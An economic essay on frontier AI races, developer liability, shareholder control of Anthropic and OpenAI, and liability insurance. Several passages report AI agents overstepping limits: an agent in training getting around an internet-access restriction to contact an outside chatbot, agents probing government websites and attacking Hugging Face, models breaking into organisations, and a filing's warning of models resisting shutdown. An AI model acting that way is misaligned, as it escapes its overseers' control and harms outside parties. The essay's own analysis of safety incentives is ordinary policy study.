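*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random, and chooses a safety level s between zero and one. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

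A team gets 1 if it wins by building a working AI, 1 − e if a rival succeeds instead, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e measures how much the team minds losing, so at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, e is 1, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by choosing just under 0.2, and would prefer a 20% chance of success to none. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety level to 0.3, so that the second team would have to abandon safety completely to catch up. The chance of disaster is then 70%. With a lead of 0.1, the chance would be 90%.

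In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e (how much the teams mind losing), up to a maximum of one. If e were 0.5, a lead of 0.3 would allow a safety level of 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and capabilities between zero and one, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows them all.

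The model leaves out liability but can easily be extended to include it. Suppose whichever team causes a disaster pays a penalty worth a quarter of the prize, and someone is left to collect it. The second team now gains from overtaking only if it can keep its own safety level above 0.2, so the leader can choose 0.5 instead of 0.3 and still win. The leader is safer here because the second team is liable. If only the leader had to pay, the second team would be as willing as before to cut its safety, and the leader would still have to go down to 0.3.

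*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) includes liability in a model of a race between two players. Each compares deploying first with coming second. A global catastrophe would hurt both players equally, whichever of them caused it, so it lowers the payoffs from first and second place by the same amount and does not affect the choice. If second place is worth nothing, a player deploys once the AI's value exceeds I/π, where I is the cost of deployment and π is the chance that the AI is safe.

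With invented figures, if I is $100 billion and π is 80%, a player deploys once the AI is worth $125 billion, whether a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion or $10 trillion. In the $1 trillion case, someone who counted both players' losses would wait until the AI was worth $625 billion.

A liability F that falls only on the player who deploys does not drop out. It raises the threshold to

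(I + (1 − π) × F) / π

A liability of $200 billion would raise it from $125 billion to $175 billion. To raise it to $625 billion, the liability would have to be $2 trillion, twice what the catastrophe would cost each player. Tan accepts that nobody could put up enough money to cover global ruin, and thinks liability would work best for disasters that society survives. He would make developers deposit the money in advance and lose it if they deployed without a safety certificate. A player might still give up the deposit to win everything, so he also proposes sharing the prize.

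Tan's result depends on the assumption that waiting does not reduce a player's own risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume instead that the danger comes from pushing the most advanced technology further and ends when both companies stop. If the danger is high compared with the extra profit, each company prefers to stop, but only if the other does too. Both stop before a certain point if each can see immediately that the other has stopped, but if the delay in finding out is long enough, they may continue until disaster strikes.

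*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that developers often have stronger models internally than they have released. The longer a rival takes to notice these models, the more a developer can gain by secretly breaking an agreement to slow down.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much of the problem liability might address. In its model, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. A common rule on their research would lengthen this to 69 months. The developers race partly to win a commercial prize and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. Liability could in principle correct the second cause, but it would not remove the prize.

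If racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes. If the chance is 25%, the prize accounts for 44%. Liability might therefore have a larger effect when the danger is smaller, and developers are also more likely to be able to pay in that case. But Gan does not model liability, and he describes his numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of the real risk.

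In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race in which unsafe choices brought faster progress but a higher chance of a setback if they won or tied. The setback fell on the player who took the risk, much as liability would, but falling behind still led people to choose unsafe development. A game is weak evidence of how a company with lawyers and a board would behave, but the result fits the delay inequality.

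### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Developers' own safety policies take competition into account. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the new framework objected to the clause allowing adjustments. In explaining the clause, OpenAI discusses changes in risk but does not mention liability.

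A rival's carelessness might also reduce the damages a developer expects to pay. If a court asks whether a developer skipped a well-established precaution, a precaution that several competitors have dropped may no longer count as well established. Competition would then increase what a developer loses by waiting and also reduce its liability.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not make a model adequately safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues at greater length that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to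 do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

This argument is about the risk to the world, not about profit or legal costs. It would also suit a company that wanted to keep its lead for other reasons, and outsiders cannot tell from the policy alone which motive the company has.

The change was smaller than it may sound. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions already said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any of its existing protections. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's protections if they were more effective and cost about the same, so a rival's behavior can raise its standards too. In April,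 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

Anthropic made a similar case to investors. According to the newsletter thezvi, its prospectus says the company will not slow down on its own and will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. The prospectus also lists uncertainty about how Anthropic will protect itself from liability for harm its models cause.

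Anthropic has also committed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, or roughly $1 billion a week, and it cannot cancel most of these contracts. A delayed launch would not waste all of this money, since Anthropic could use the computers for existing models or more safety tests, but it would have to keep paying while the new model earned nothing.

### The pauses of 2026

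Competition leaves developers some room for caution, since both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work voluntarily in 2026. In August, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Axios reported the pause along with OpenAI's plan to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, and Help Net Security reported that OpenAI held back the large run because of cyber risks.

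OpenAI stopped more work in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. It paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, and said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to the chatbot episode, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites.

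Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It announced this in an August post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

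Liability is not among the reasons reported for any of these decisions. It may still have played a part, because a company that expects lawsuits has good reason not to discuss them in public. But the reported reasons were specific failures of control, which could have persuaded a developer to stop even if it faced no liability.

The pauses are consistent with the delay inequality. After an agent escapes, another accident looks much more likely, so a week of repairs reduces the risk by more than a week of routine tests would. Pausing may also have done little commercial harm. thezvi writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, which includes OpenAI's August pause. But Anthropic had paused some work too, and customers had other reasons to prefer one company's models, so this does not show that longer pauses would do equally little harm.

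Industry leaders have said they would prefer to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic made a unilateral commitment only to the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed with the essay's aim and promised that OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators too, but Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

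The reported proposals rely on outside checks and coordination rather than larger damages. Gan notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed later in September, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop. In his model, the accord would not slow the race because each developer would still gain as much as before from speeding up.

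Evaluators inside the companies could make a joint slowdown easier by showing each developer whether its rivals had paused. But Fudenberg and Koh find that quicker detection can also make a slowdown harder when companies only partly trust each other. A developer that expects to learn quickly of a rival's pause loses little by waiting for the rival to pause first, and neither will pause if both wait.

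## Do investors pass liability pressure on to managers?

Investors lose money when a company they own pays damages, so they might press its managers to be careful even when the managers would rather race. They would have to foresee the liability, pay less for shares in riskier companies, and have some power over the managers.

### What buyers of Anthropic's shares knew

Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it warned investors of risks including models that resist shutdown, lawsuits over harm, and threats to humanity's existence. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risk section made up nearly a third of the filing. But Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies listings, pointed out that companies commonly disclose very long lists of risks.

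Investors also had a recent example of legal trouble. Two days before Anthropic set its share price, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. OpenAI disputes the allegations. Anthropic's own models had broken into three organisations, yet it sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range that Business Today says it had set the week before. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, while the Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares on the same exchange, lost more than 2%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*.

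Buyers may still have taken liability into account. Someone who saw a 5% chance that an accident would make the shares worthless could reasonably have paid $83 if she thought they would otherwise be worth about $87.40. The high price shows that investors expected large profits, but we can't tell from it what they would have paid for the same company without the risk.

The first-day rise of $14.17 a share is even weaker evidence about liability. A 1% chance of a $100 billion payment has an expected cost of $1 billion, or between five and six cents a share, which is too small to detect in a rise of that size.

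To influence managers, the share price would also have to respond to their safety effort. If extra tests halved that 1% chance, each share should gain about three cents, but only if investors knew about the tests and believed they worked. Investors can see revenue much more easily. Anthropic's sales grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slower than before, and thezvi writes that the company's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4% on the news. A manager who watches the share price will therefore learn far more about how investors view her sales than about how they view her tests.

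### Share prices after AI incidents

Researchers can estimate how investors react to an accident by comparing the company's share price with the price they would expect given movements in the wider market. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms* (2024) did this for five American financial companies and found an average loss of 21%. With so few companies, one extreme case could account for most of that figure. One loss of 85% and four of 5% would also average 21%. None of the five was a developer of frontier models. Even for cyberattacks, where researchers have hundreds of cases, they disagree about whether the average effect is distinguishable from ordinary price movements.

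No comparable study of court verdicts against frontier developers seems to exist. OpenAI is unlisted, and Anthropic has been listed too briefly for such a study. Meta's shares rose on the news of both its 2019 penalty and its 2026 settlement, so investors may have expected them. If so, the price had already fallen before anyone knew the final figure, and a study of the settlement day alone would miss that fall.

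### The most that shareholders can lose

Anthropic could easily pay an ordinary claim. In mid-2026, it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, and a $10 billion judgment would have taken less than 8% of the total. The listing brought in another $79.4 billion before fees, and business partners agreed to buy $26 billion of shares separately. But Business Today reports that Anthropic owed more than $70 billion for computing over the following 12 months.

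A catastrophe could cost far more than Anthropic is worth. Suppose a catastrophe would do $5 trillion of harm, and extra tests would reduce the chance of it by one percentage point. The tests would be worth $50 billion to society as a whole. Anthropic's shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, which was about $1.5 trillion at the listing price, so the tests would be worth at most $15 billion to them. If the tests cost $20 billion, shareholders who cared only about money would oppose them.

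Victims might collect much less than shareholders lost. Most of the $1.5 trillion reflects expected future profits, which a catastrophe could destroy. Victims would also have to share what was left. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid first, and accident victims share the rest with ordinary suppliers. If Anthropic had $200 billion left for suppliers claiming $300 billion and victims claiming $5 trillion, both groups would receive less than four cents on the dollar.

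Manville, an asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 when it faced more than 16,500 lawsuits. It set up a fund of over $2 billion for victims, but Hou (2023) reports in *Limited Liability* that by 2019 successful claimants were receiving only 5.1% of what they were owed. The shareholders paid nothing beyond what they had invested.

### The case for making shareholders pay the rest

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman argued that there may be no good reason to limit shareholders' liability when a company injures outsiders. They would keep limited liability for debts to lenders and suppliers, who can choose whether to do business with the company, as accident victims usually cannot.

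Under their rule, each shareholder would pay unpaid damages in proportion to her holding. If Anthropic left $1 trillion unpaid, someone who had owned $15,000 of its shares when it was worth $1.5 trillion would owe $10,000. At present, she has no financial reason to ask whether the worst accident would cost $2 trillion or $20 trillion, since she loses her $15,000 either way. If she had to pay part of the difference, she would have a reason to ask, and to pay less for shares of a company that ignored the danger.

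Hansmann and Kraakman argue that limited liability discourages precautions and also draws too much money into dangerous industries, because investors receive the profits without bearing all the harm. They add that it rewards companies for borrowing more, or for closing down before victims discover their injuries. They cite research showing that small companies in hazardous industries multiplied unusually fast between 1967 and 1980, apparently to shield larger companies' assets from damages. An AI developer could similarly put its most dangerous product in a separate company with little money.

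They accept that the rule would have limits. In the same example, a founder with more than 1% of Anthropic would owe over $10 billion, probably more than he had left once his shares were worthless. Under unlimited liability, shareholders could therefore lose more than their investment, but no more than their personal wealth.

The main objections are practical. Hou summarises the argument that collecting from a listed company's many shareholders would be expensive and that wealthy ones could hide their assets. For example, a rich investor might hold her shares through a company that owned nothing else. Defenders of limited liability also say that cautious people would refuse to fund risky but useful businesses if they could lose their savings as well as their investment.

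Hou argues that a company that pays for all the harm it does but receives only part of the benefit may produce too little. Limited liability leads it to produce more but take less care. In Hou's model, this can be worthwhile if outsiders benefit greatly and the company has little competition. If many companies compete, output is already high, and making them pay for more of the harm improves safety without reducing output much. AI customers may gain a great deal from the technology, but developers also compete hard, so it is hard to tell from the model whether limited liability is worthwhile for AI.

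### When owners' liability has changed safety

Hansmann and Kraakman thought the question depended on evidence that was hard to obtain. Some of that evidence has since come from industrial pollution. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up an insolvent subsidiary's pollution. Courts in some parts of the United States had previously held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary or could have. Courts elsewhere already used a narrower rule, so the decision changed little there.

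Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to estimate the effect of owners' liability. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants using the same chemicals, across the two kinds of region.

Where parent companies gained protection, plants released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years, compared with plants elsewhere. They also made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their equipment and processes. Akey and Appel found no clear change in production or employment, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they took less care rather than because they produced more. Plants without a parent company, which the decision should not have affected, showed no increase.

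Investors seem to have valued this protection, since the shares of the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the court's hearing. Managers responded too, particularly at plants with publicly traded parents, where pollution rose by about 17%. The increase was concentrated in companies whose executive pay rewarded volatile share prices, as stock options do.

An owner's liability can therefore affect how carefully people work inside the business it owns. But the owners in this study were mostly companies that could appoint a plant's directors and approve its spending. A pension fund that owns 0.1% of an AI developer has no such control, even if it bears its full share of a loss.

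Banks provide evidence about ordinary shareholders. Before the 1930s, many American bank shareholders had double liability. If the bank failed, they could lose their investment and then owe more, usually up to the face value of their shares. *Shareholder liability and bank failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 banks of similar size in neighbouring states with different rules during the Great Depression. The rate of financial distress was 29% higher among banks whose shareholders had limited liability. For example, if 20 out of 100 banks with stronger shareholder liability had run into trouble, about 26 out of 100 banks with limited liability would have.

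Neighbouring states could differ in other ways, such as how badly the Depression hit them. Aldunate and colleagues therefore checked their result using nationally regulated banks, which faced the same rules in every state, and the result held.

The lesson for AI developers is weaker. The main shareholders of a small local bank might know its managers or run it themselves. Double liability can also make depositors less watchful, because they expect shareholders to cover some of the losses. And a second payment equal to the investment would only double the most that shareholders could lose, from $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion at Anthropic's listing price. That would still be less than the $5 trillion of harm in the example.

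### Who has the votes at Anthropic?

Even investors who understand the danger cannot easily make Anthropic act on it. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes five classes of shares with very different rights.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One for each share |
| F | The seven founders, jointly | 50.1% of the total on most matters |
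| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| N | Google, Amazon and other business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |

The founders vote through a single Class F share, which keeps 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues, so they would win on an ordinary matter even if every other shareholder voted against them. They lose this power only after their group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row and another 450 days have passed.

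The founders' majority does not apply to the election of the directors whom the Trust chooses. Five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic run the Trust, which exists to make sure the company combines profit with its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees will lose no money if Anthropic pays damages, so liability gives them little personal reason to choose safety-minded directors. The harm that led to the damages might give them a reason, because it would conflict with the mission.

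Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed the Trust as Anthropic's lawyers, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. They presented this as a safeguard for investors. In the listed company, thezvi writes, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, so insiders now seem to control that safeguard.

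Anthropic's directors must also balance shareholders' interests against its public mission. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Those investors might fear that Anthropic will spend too much on safety. A lower share price for that reason would press managers to spend less on safety, whereas liability pressure would press them to spend more.

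Investors without votes still have some influence. They can sell their shares, which lowers the value of the founders' shares and makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. This threat is weak for now because Anthropic has just raised about $105 billion, but it may need more to meet its computing commitments. Partners that sell Anthropic's models could also apply pressure. Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft bring in about 48% of Anthropic's revenue, and a partner that feared a lawsuit could refuse to offer a dangerous model, though it would lose sales.

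### OpenAI's foundation and its delayed listing

OpenAI also separates control from most of the financial interest. Under its October 2025 reorganisation, a nonprofit foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. At the time, the foundation owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, though later share sales may have reduced both figures. Unlike Anthropic's Trust, the foundation would lose a great deal of money if OpenAI paid heavy damages. But the foundation's directors, like Anthropic's trustees, would not lose that money personally.

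Investors may have more influence over OpenAI than its rules give them. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft had no vote on the decision. But it offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, which made employees' threat to leave much more credible. Microsoft was protecting its investment from the loss of a chief executive. It is not known to have used similar pressure to demand more safety work.

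Altman has said OpenAI put off listing its shares because of safety. In September 2026, he told Fortune it would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public, given "everything happening with safety". Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, quote him saying he was happy to do this work "as a private company".

Safety was probably not the only reason OpenAI put off going public. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, notes that The New York Times had reported in June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, that the company was leaning toward waiting until 2027. A major consideration at the time was the listing of SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then quickly fallen.

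For *Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Oura Have Delayed Their IPOs*, Taube asked three finance professors about the delays. They mentioned unsettled markets, high interest rates, and investors' questions about profits and spending. OpenAI had lost nearly $39 billion the year before. But two of the three, including Ritter, also thought safety concerns had played a part. Altman's explanation is therefore believable but incomplete.

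He also warned that Wall Street's short-term expectations could conflict with slowing down for safety, according to Yeniçağ's *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı*, a Turkish report on his remarks to journalists. This suggests he does not expect fear of liability to make shareholders demand a slowdown. He may be wrong, and a chief executive has his own reasons to avoid public investors' questions, but he knows better than most people what OpenAI's existing investors ask for.

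### Freedom to do more, or less

Leaders who can ignore investors can spend more on safety than liability alone would justify. Suppose a set of tests would cost a developer $150 million, save it $100 million in expected damages, and prevent $400 million of expected harm. Investors who cared only about money would reject the tests. Founders who held a majority of votes and did not want to hurt people could run them anyway.

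The same founders could also do less than liability would justify. If the tests cost only $50 million, investors would want them, but founders in a hurry to beat a rival could refuse. Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to do the same at Meta.

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to use their freedom for safety. On the day Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei said it would not "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Altman says he is willing to tell investors about a decision "extremely against your financial interest", as Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports. Ordinary investors could do little if either man changed his mind.

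OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August 2026 because of the Hugging Face attack. A board that answered to ordinary shareholders might also have allowed this expensive change, since another attack could have cost shareholders a lot of money. A precaution that clearly cost investors more than it saved them would better test whether OpenAI's board acts differently. OpenAI's pauses may qualify, but nobody outside the company knows how much they cost or how much liability they avoided.

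### Investors who own several rivals

Some investors own shares in several AI companies, which can lead them to want safety tests that each company would skip on its own. In the earlier example of two equally advanced developers, neither would test alone, because testing would gain it $90 million but lose it $200 million of expected value to its rival. An investor who owned 5% of each would lose $10 million on the developer that tested and gain $10 million on the rival. She would also gain 5% of the $90 million, or $4.5 million, so she would want the tests.

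An investor who owns shares in every developer would also bear more of the damage an accident did to the industry. If an accident at one developer cost it $10 billion and its competitors $90 billion through stricter rules and lost customers, someone who owned 1% of that developer alone would lose $100 million. Someone who owned 1% of every company would lose $1 billion. The study of five financial companies found a small effect of this kind. The wider industry lost 0.13% of its share value over three days, which would be $1.3 billion for every $1 trillion of shares.

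Rose and Squire (2011), in *Intraportfolio Litigation*, argue that diversified investors already have a reason to stop one of their companies from harming another, but lack an affordable way to do it. These investors own small parts of many companies, know little about what happens inside them, and would each have to pay for monitoring that benefits all the other investors. They usually tie a manager's pay to her own company's share price, which rewards her for gains made at the expense of their other companies.

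Lawsuits can help with this. Suppose a fund owns shares in both the dairy and the AI developer from the fictitious milk case. If the dairy sues the developer for its losses, the fund mostly pays itself and loses money on legal fees. But the judgment moves the cost to the accounts of the company that caused it. The developer's profits fall, and so does any pay that depends on them. Rose and Squire see liability as a way to inform shareholders who already bear the cost.

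Common owners still have no financial reason to count harm that falls outside their portfolios, such as the harm to the families who drank the milk. They may also prefer weaker competition because it raises prices, or faster spending on AI because it benefits other companies they own. Nvidia, for example, bought shares in Anthropic's private placement and also sells chips to AI developers, who would buy fewer of them if they slowed down.

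Google and Amazon, the investors best placed to understand the danger, have almost no voting rights in Anthropic because they hold Class N shares. Both sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's, so an accident at Anthropic could hurt their own AI businesses as well as their investment. Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them, so a sale would give votes to the buyer rather than to Google or Amazon.

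## How much does insurance matter compared with the other weak links?

In a catastrophe, limited liability spares shareholders any damages beyond what the company can pay. Insurance covers part of the rest. The company usually pays a deductible first, the insurer then pays up to the policy limit, and the company owes whatever is left. How much insurance weakens the incentive to be careful depends on the size of the policy and on whether the premium falls when the company takes more care.

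### When insurance leaves the incentive intact

Many Europeans once thought liability insurance immoral because it let people escape the penalty for their carelessness, and the Soviet Union banned it completely. In *On Liability and Insurance*, Shavell (1982) worked out when insurance makes people less careful. He later illustrated the result with numbers in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*.

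Suppose a precaution costs $1,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. If the insurer can see whether its customer takes the precaution, it charges $7,000 for full cover with the precaution and $10,000 without it. The customer spends $1,000 to save $3,000, just as he would without insurance.

If the insurer cannot see whether the customer takes the precaution, full cover costs $10,000 either way, so he doesn't take it. But the insurer can offer a policy that pays only $60,000. The customer would then pay $40,000 himself after an accident, so the precaution saves him $1,200 on average and he takes it. The insurer can predict this and charge only $4,200. Shavell shows that a cautious customer may prefer this policy to full cover. In other cases, the customer would have to keep so much of the risk that he would rather buy more insurance and take less care.

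Shavell also expects insurers to refuse to cover deliberate carelessness, because the extra premium would cost more than the precaution. He gives the example of a company that deliberately decides to ignore a safety regulation. An AI developer that knowingly broke the safety framework it must publish under California law might therefore have to pay the damages itself. This is a prediction from theory, and a particular insurance policy could be worded differently.

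In Shavell's basic model, banning insurance does no good even when insurers cannot see how careful their customers are. The injurer pays for all the harm, directly or through premiums, and victims receive full compensation. Shavell accepts that a ban could help if injurers often escape liability or cannot afford to pay. Both problems are likely with AI.

### Adding insurance to the formula

If the premium does not respond to care, a person's gain through her shares from extra safety effort becomes

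ownership share × horizon weight × fall in the probability of a loss × size of the loss × (1 − insured share)

In the Anthropic example, Dario Amodei gained $650,000 from tests that cut the chance of a $10 billion loss by one percentage point. If insurance covered $300 million of that loss, or 3%, his gain would fall to $630,500. If the loss were only $200 million, he would gain $13,000 without insurance and nothing with the same policy, because it would cover the whole loss.

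The formula multiplies its terms, so insurance removes the same percentage of the incentive however weak the other terms are. If Amodei's horizon weight were one tenth instead of one half, he would gain $130,000 from preventing the larger accident. Insurance would still remove 3% of that gain, which would be only $3,900.

The table shows how much each change to the example, including insurance, would reduce Amodei's gain if made alone. A costlier delay does not change what he gains from a safer model, but he pays 1.3% of the extra cost through his shares.

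| Change | $200 million loss | $10 billion loss | $5 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain before any change | $13,000 | $650,000 | $325 million |
| Insurance pays the first $300 million, at a flat premium | $13,000 | $19,500 | $19,500 |
| Horizon weight falls from one half to one quarter | $6,500 | $325,000 | $162.5 million |
| Company can pay no more than $1.5 trillion | Nothing | Nothing | $227.5 million |
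| Delay costs $50 million more | $650,000 | $650,000 | $650,000 |

For the $10 billion loss, halving his horizon weight reduces his gain nearly 17 times as much as insurance does. A delay that costs another $50 million, or about 0.003% of Anthropic's value at its listing, cancels his gain. For the $5 trillion loss, the limit on what the company can pay matters most, and insurance makes almost no difference.

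Insurance reduces the incentive to prevent a $200 million loss more, since it removes all of it. But even without insurance, a delay that cost the company $1 million would have offset that incentive, because it would have cost Amodei $13,000, as much as he stood to gain by preventing the loss. Insurance therefore changes his decision about small losses only if the tests are very cheap.

A policy of this size also has little effect on the company's own decision. Preventing the $10 billion accident is worth $100 million to Anthropic without insurance and $97 million with it, so the policy changes the decision only if the tests cost between those two amounts. By contrast, Amodei's short horizon made his interests differ from the company's whenever the delay cost between $50 million and $100 million.

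All this depends on the policy being small compared with the loss. Trout's upper estimate of what insurers could cover for one company was about $20 billion. If Anthropic bought that much at a flat premium, it would have no financial incentive to prevent the $10 billion accident.

Governments can weaken incentives in the same way. Trout points out that a government cannot credibly promise never to rescue an important industry or compensate the victims of a disaster, and that it often charges nothing for this protection. If Amodei expected the government to pay half of the $10 billion, his gain would fall by $325,000. An unspoken expectation of rescue could therefore weaken incentives far more than a $300 million insurance policy.

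### How much cover do AI developers have?

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk, though one person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that the true figure was much lower. No later figure has become public. Even $300 million is small compared with the claims that developers face. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied. A $300 million policy would have covered a fifth of that, if it covered copyright at all.

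Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying part of this settlement from its own funds, though it is unclear how much. Some AI companies have considered self-insurance, which means setting aside investors' money for future claims. This doesn't weaken the incentive to be careful as ordinary insurance can, because the loss still falls on the company and its owners.

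Anthropic warned investors before its listing that its insurance might not be enough. According to the National Law Review, it said that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophe. Insurers' finances support the warning. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at around $1.1 trillion, which must also cover hurricanes, car crashes and all their other risks. The full surplus would pay for less than a quarter of a $5 trillion catastrophe.

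Developers' ordinary policies may cover smaller claims even if they don't mention AI. A policy for professional errors might pay if an AI agent put a bug in a customer's code, and a general liability policy might pay if the agent caused an injury. American courts tend to interpret an ambiguous policy in the policyholder's favour, so an insurer that never considered AI could have to pay. But all the lawsuits that arise from one mistake share a single per-claim limit. In one of Trout's examples, a data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, and an insurer with a limit of $5 million per claim pays no more than $5 million in total.

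Insurers are now trying not to cover AI by accident. They have filed exclusions for generative AI in 49 states, but Bloomberg Law says they have made limited use of them so far. It says policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyberattacks and professional services, which insurers could also apply to AI.

Special AI insurance policies can fill some of these gaps, but Bloomberg Law notes that they have their own. Some cover only a listed model used for a declared purpose. Others exclude any system whose workings the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most claims against a frontier developer.

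Each exclusion leaves part of the loss with the company. If Anthropic had no insurance, Amodei would gain another $19,500 from the tests that prevent a $10 billion accident. The original delay, which lowers the company's value by 0.5%, would still cost him $97.5 million, or 5,000 times that additional gain.

### How insurance could make a developer more careful

Insurance can also strengthen an already weak safety incentive. Trout argues that it reduces harm when insurers prevent more harm than they cause by making their customers less careful. This is more likely if companies were taking too little care before they were insured, because an insurer can improve little when its customers already take every worthwhile precaution.

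A premium is due every year, but an accident may happen long after the people responsible have left. Suppose insurance covers the full $200 million loss, and the insurer can see the tests and believes they work. The tests reduce the claims it expects by $2 million, so it cuts the premium by the same amount. If Anthropic gets this saving while Amodei still owns his shares, he gains $26,000, twice what he would have gained without insurance.

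The insurer doesn't have to return the whole saving for this to work. Let w be the executive's horizon weight and r the fraction of the saving that the insurer passes on to the company in a lower premium. Full insurance strengthens the executive's incentive if

r > w

With a horizon weight of one half, the premium has to fall by more than $1 million. If the executive expected to sell nearly all his shares before an accident, giving him a horizon weight of one tenth, a fall of just over $200,000 would be enough. Insurance is therefore most likely to help where executives have the shortest horizons.

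But insurers usually renew policies each year, and an annual premium covers only that year's risk. If the accident were equally likely to happen in any of the next ten years, this year's premium would fall by only $200,000, and the rest of the saving would come later. An executive who left after two years would benefit from only two of the ten reductions.

Premiums may also make people notice the risk. Trout cites research finding that people, including managers, often treat a very small chance of disaster as zero. A premium, by contrast, is a certain expense in this year's budget, so someone has to approve it and may ask how to reduce it.

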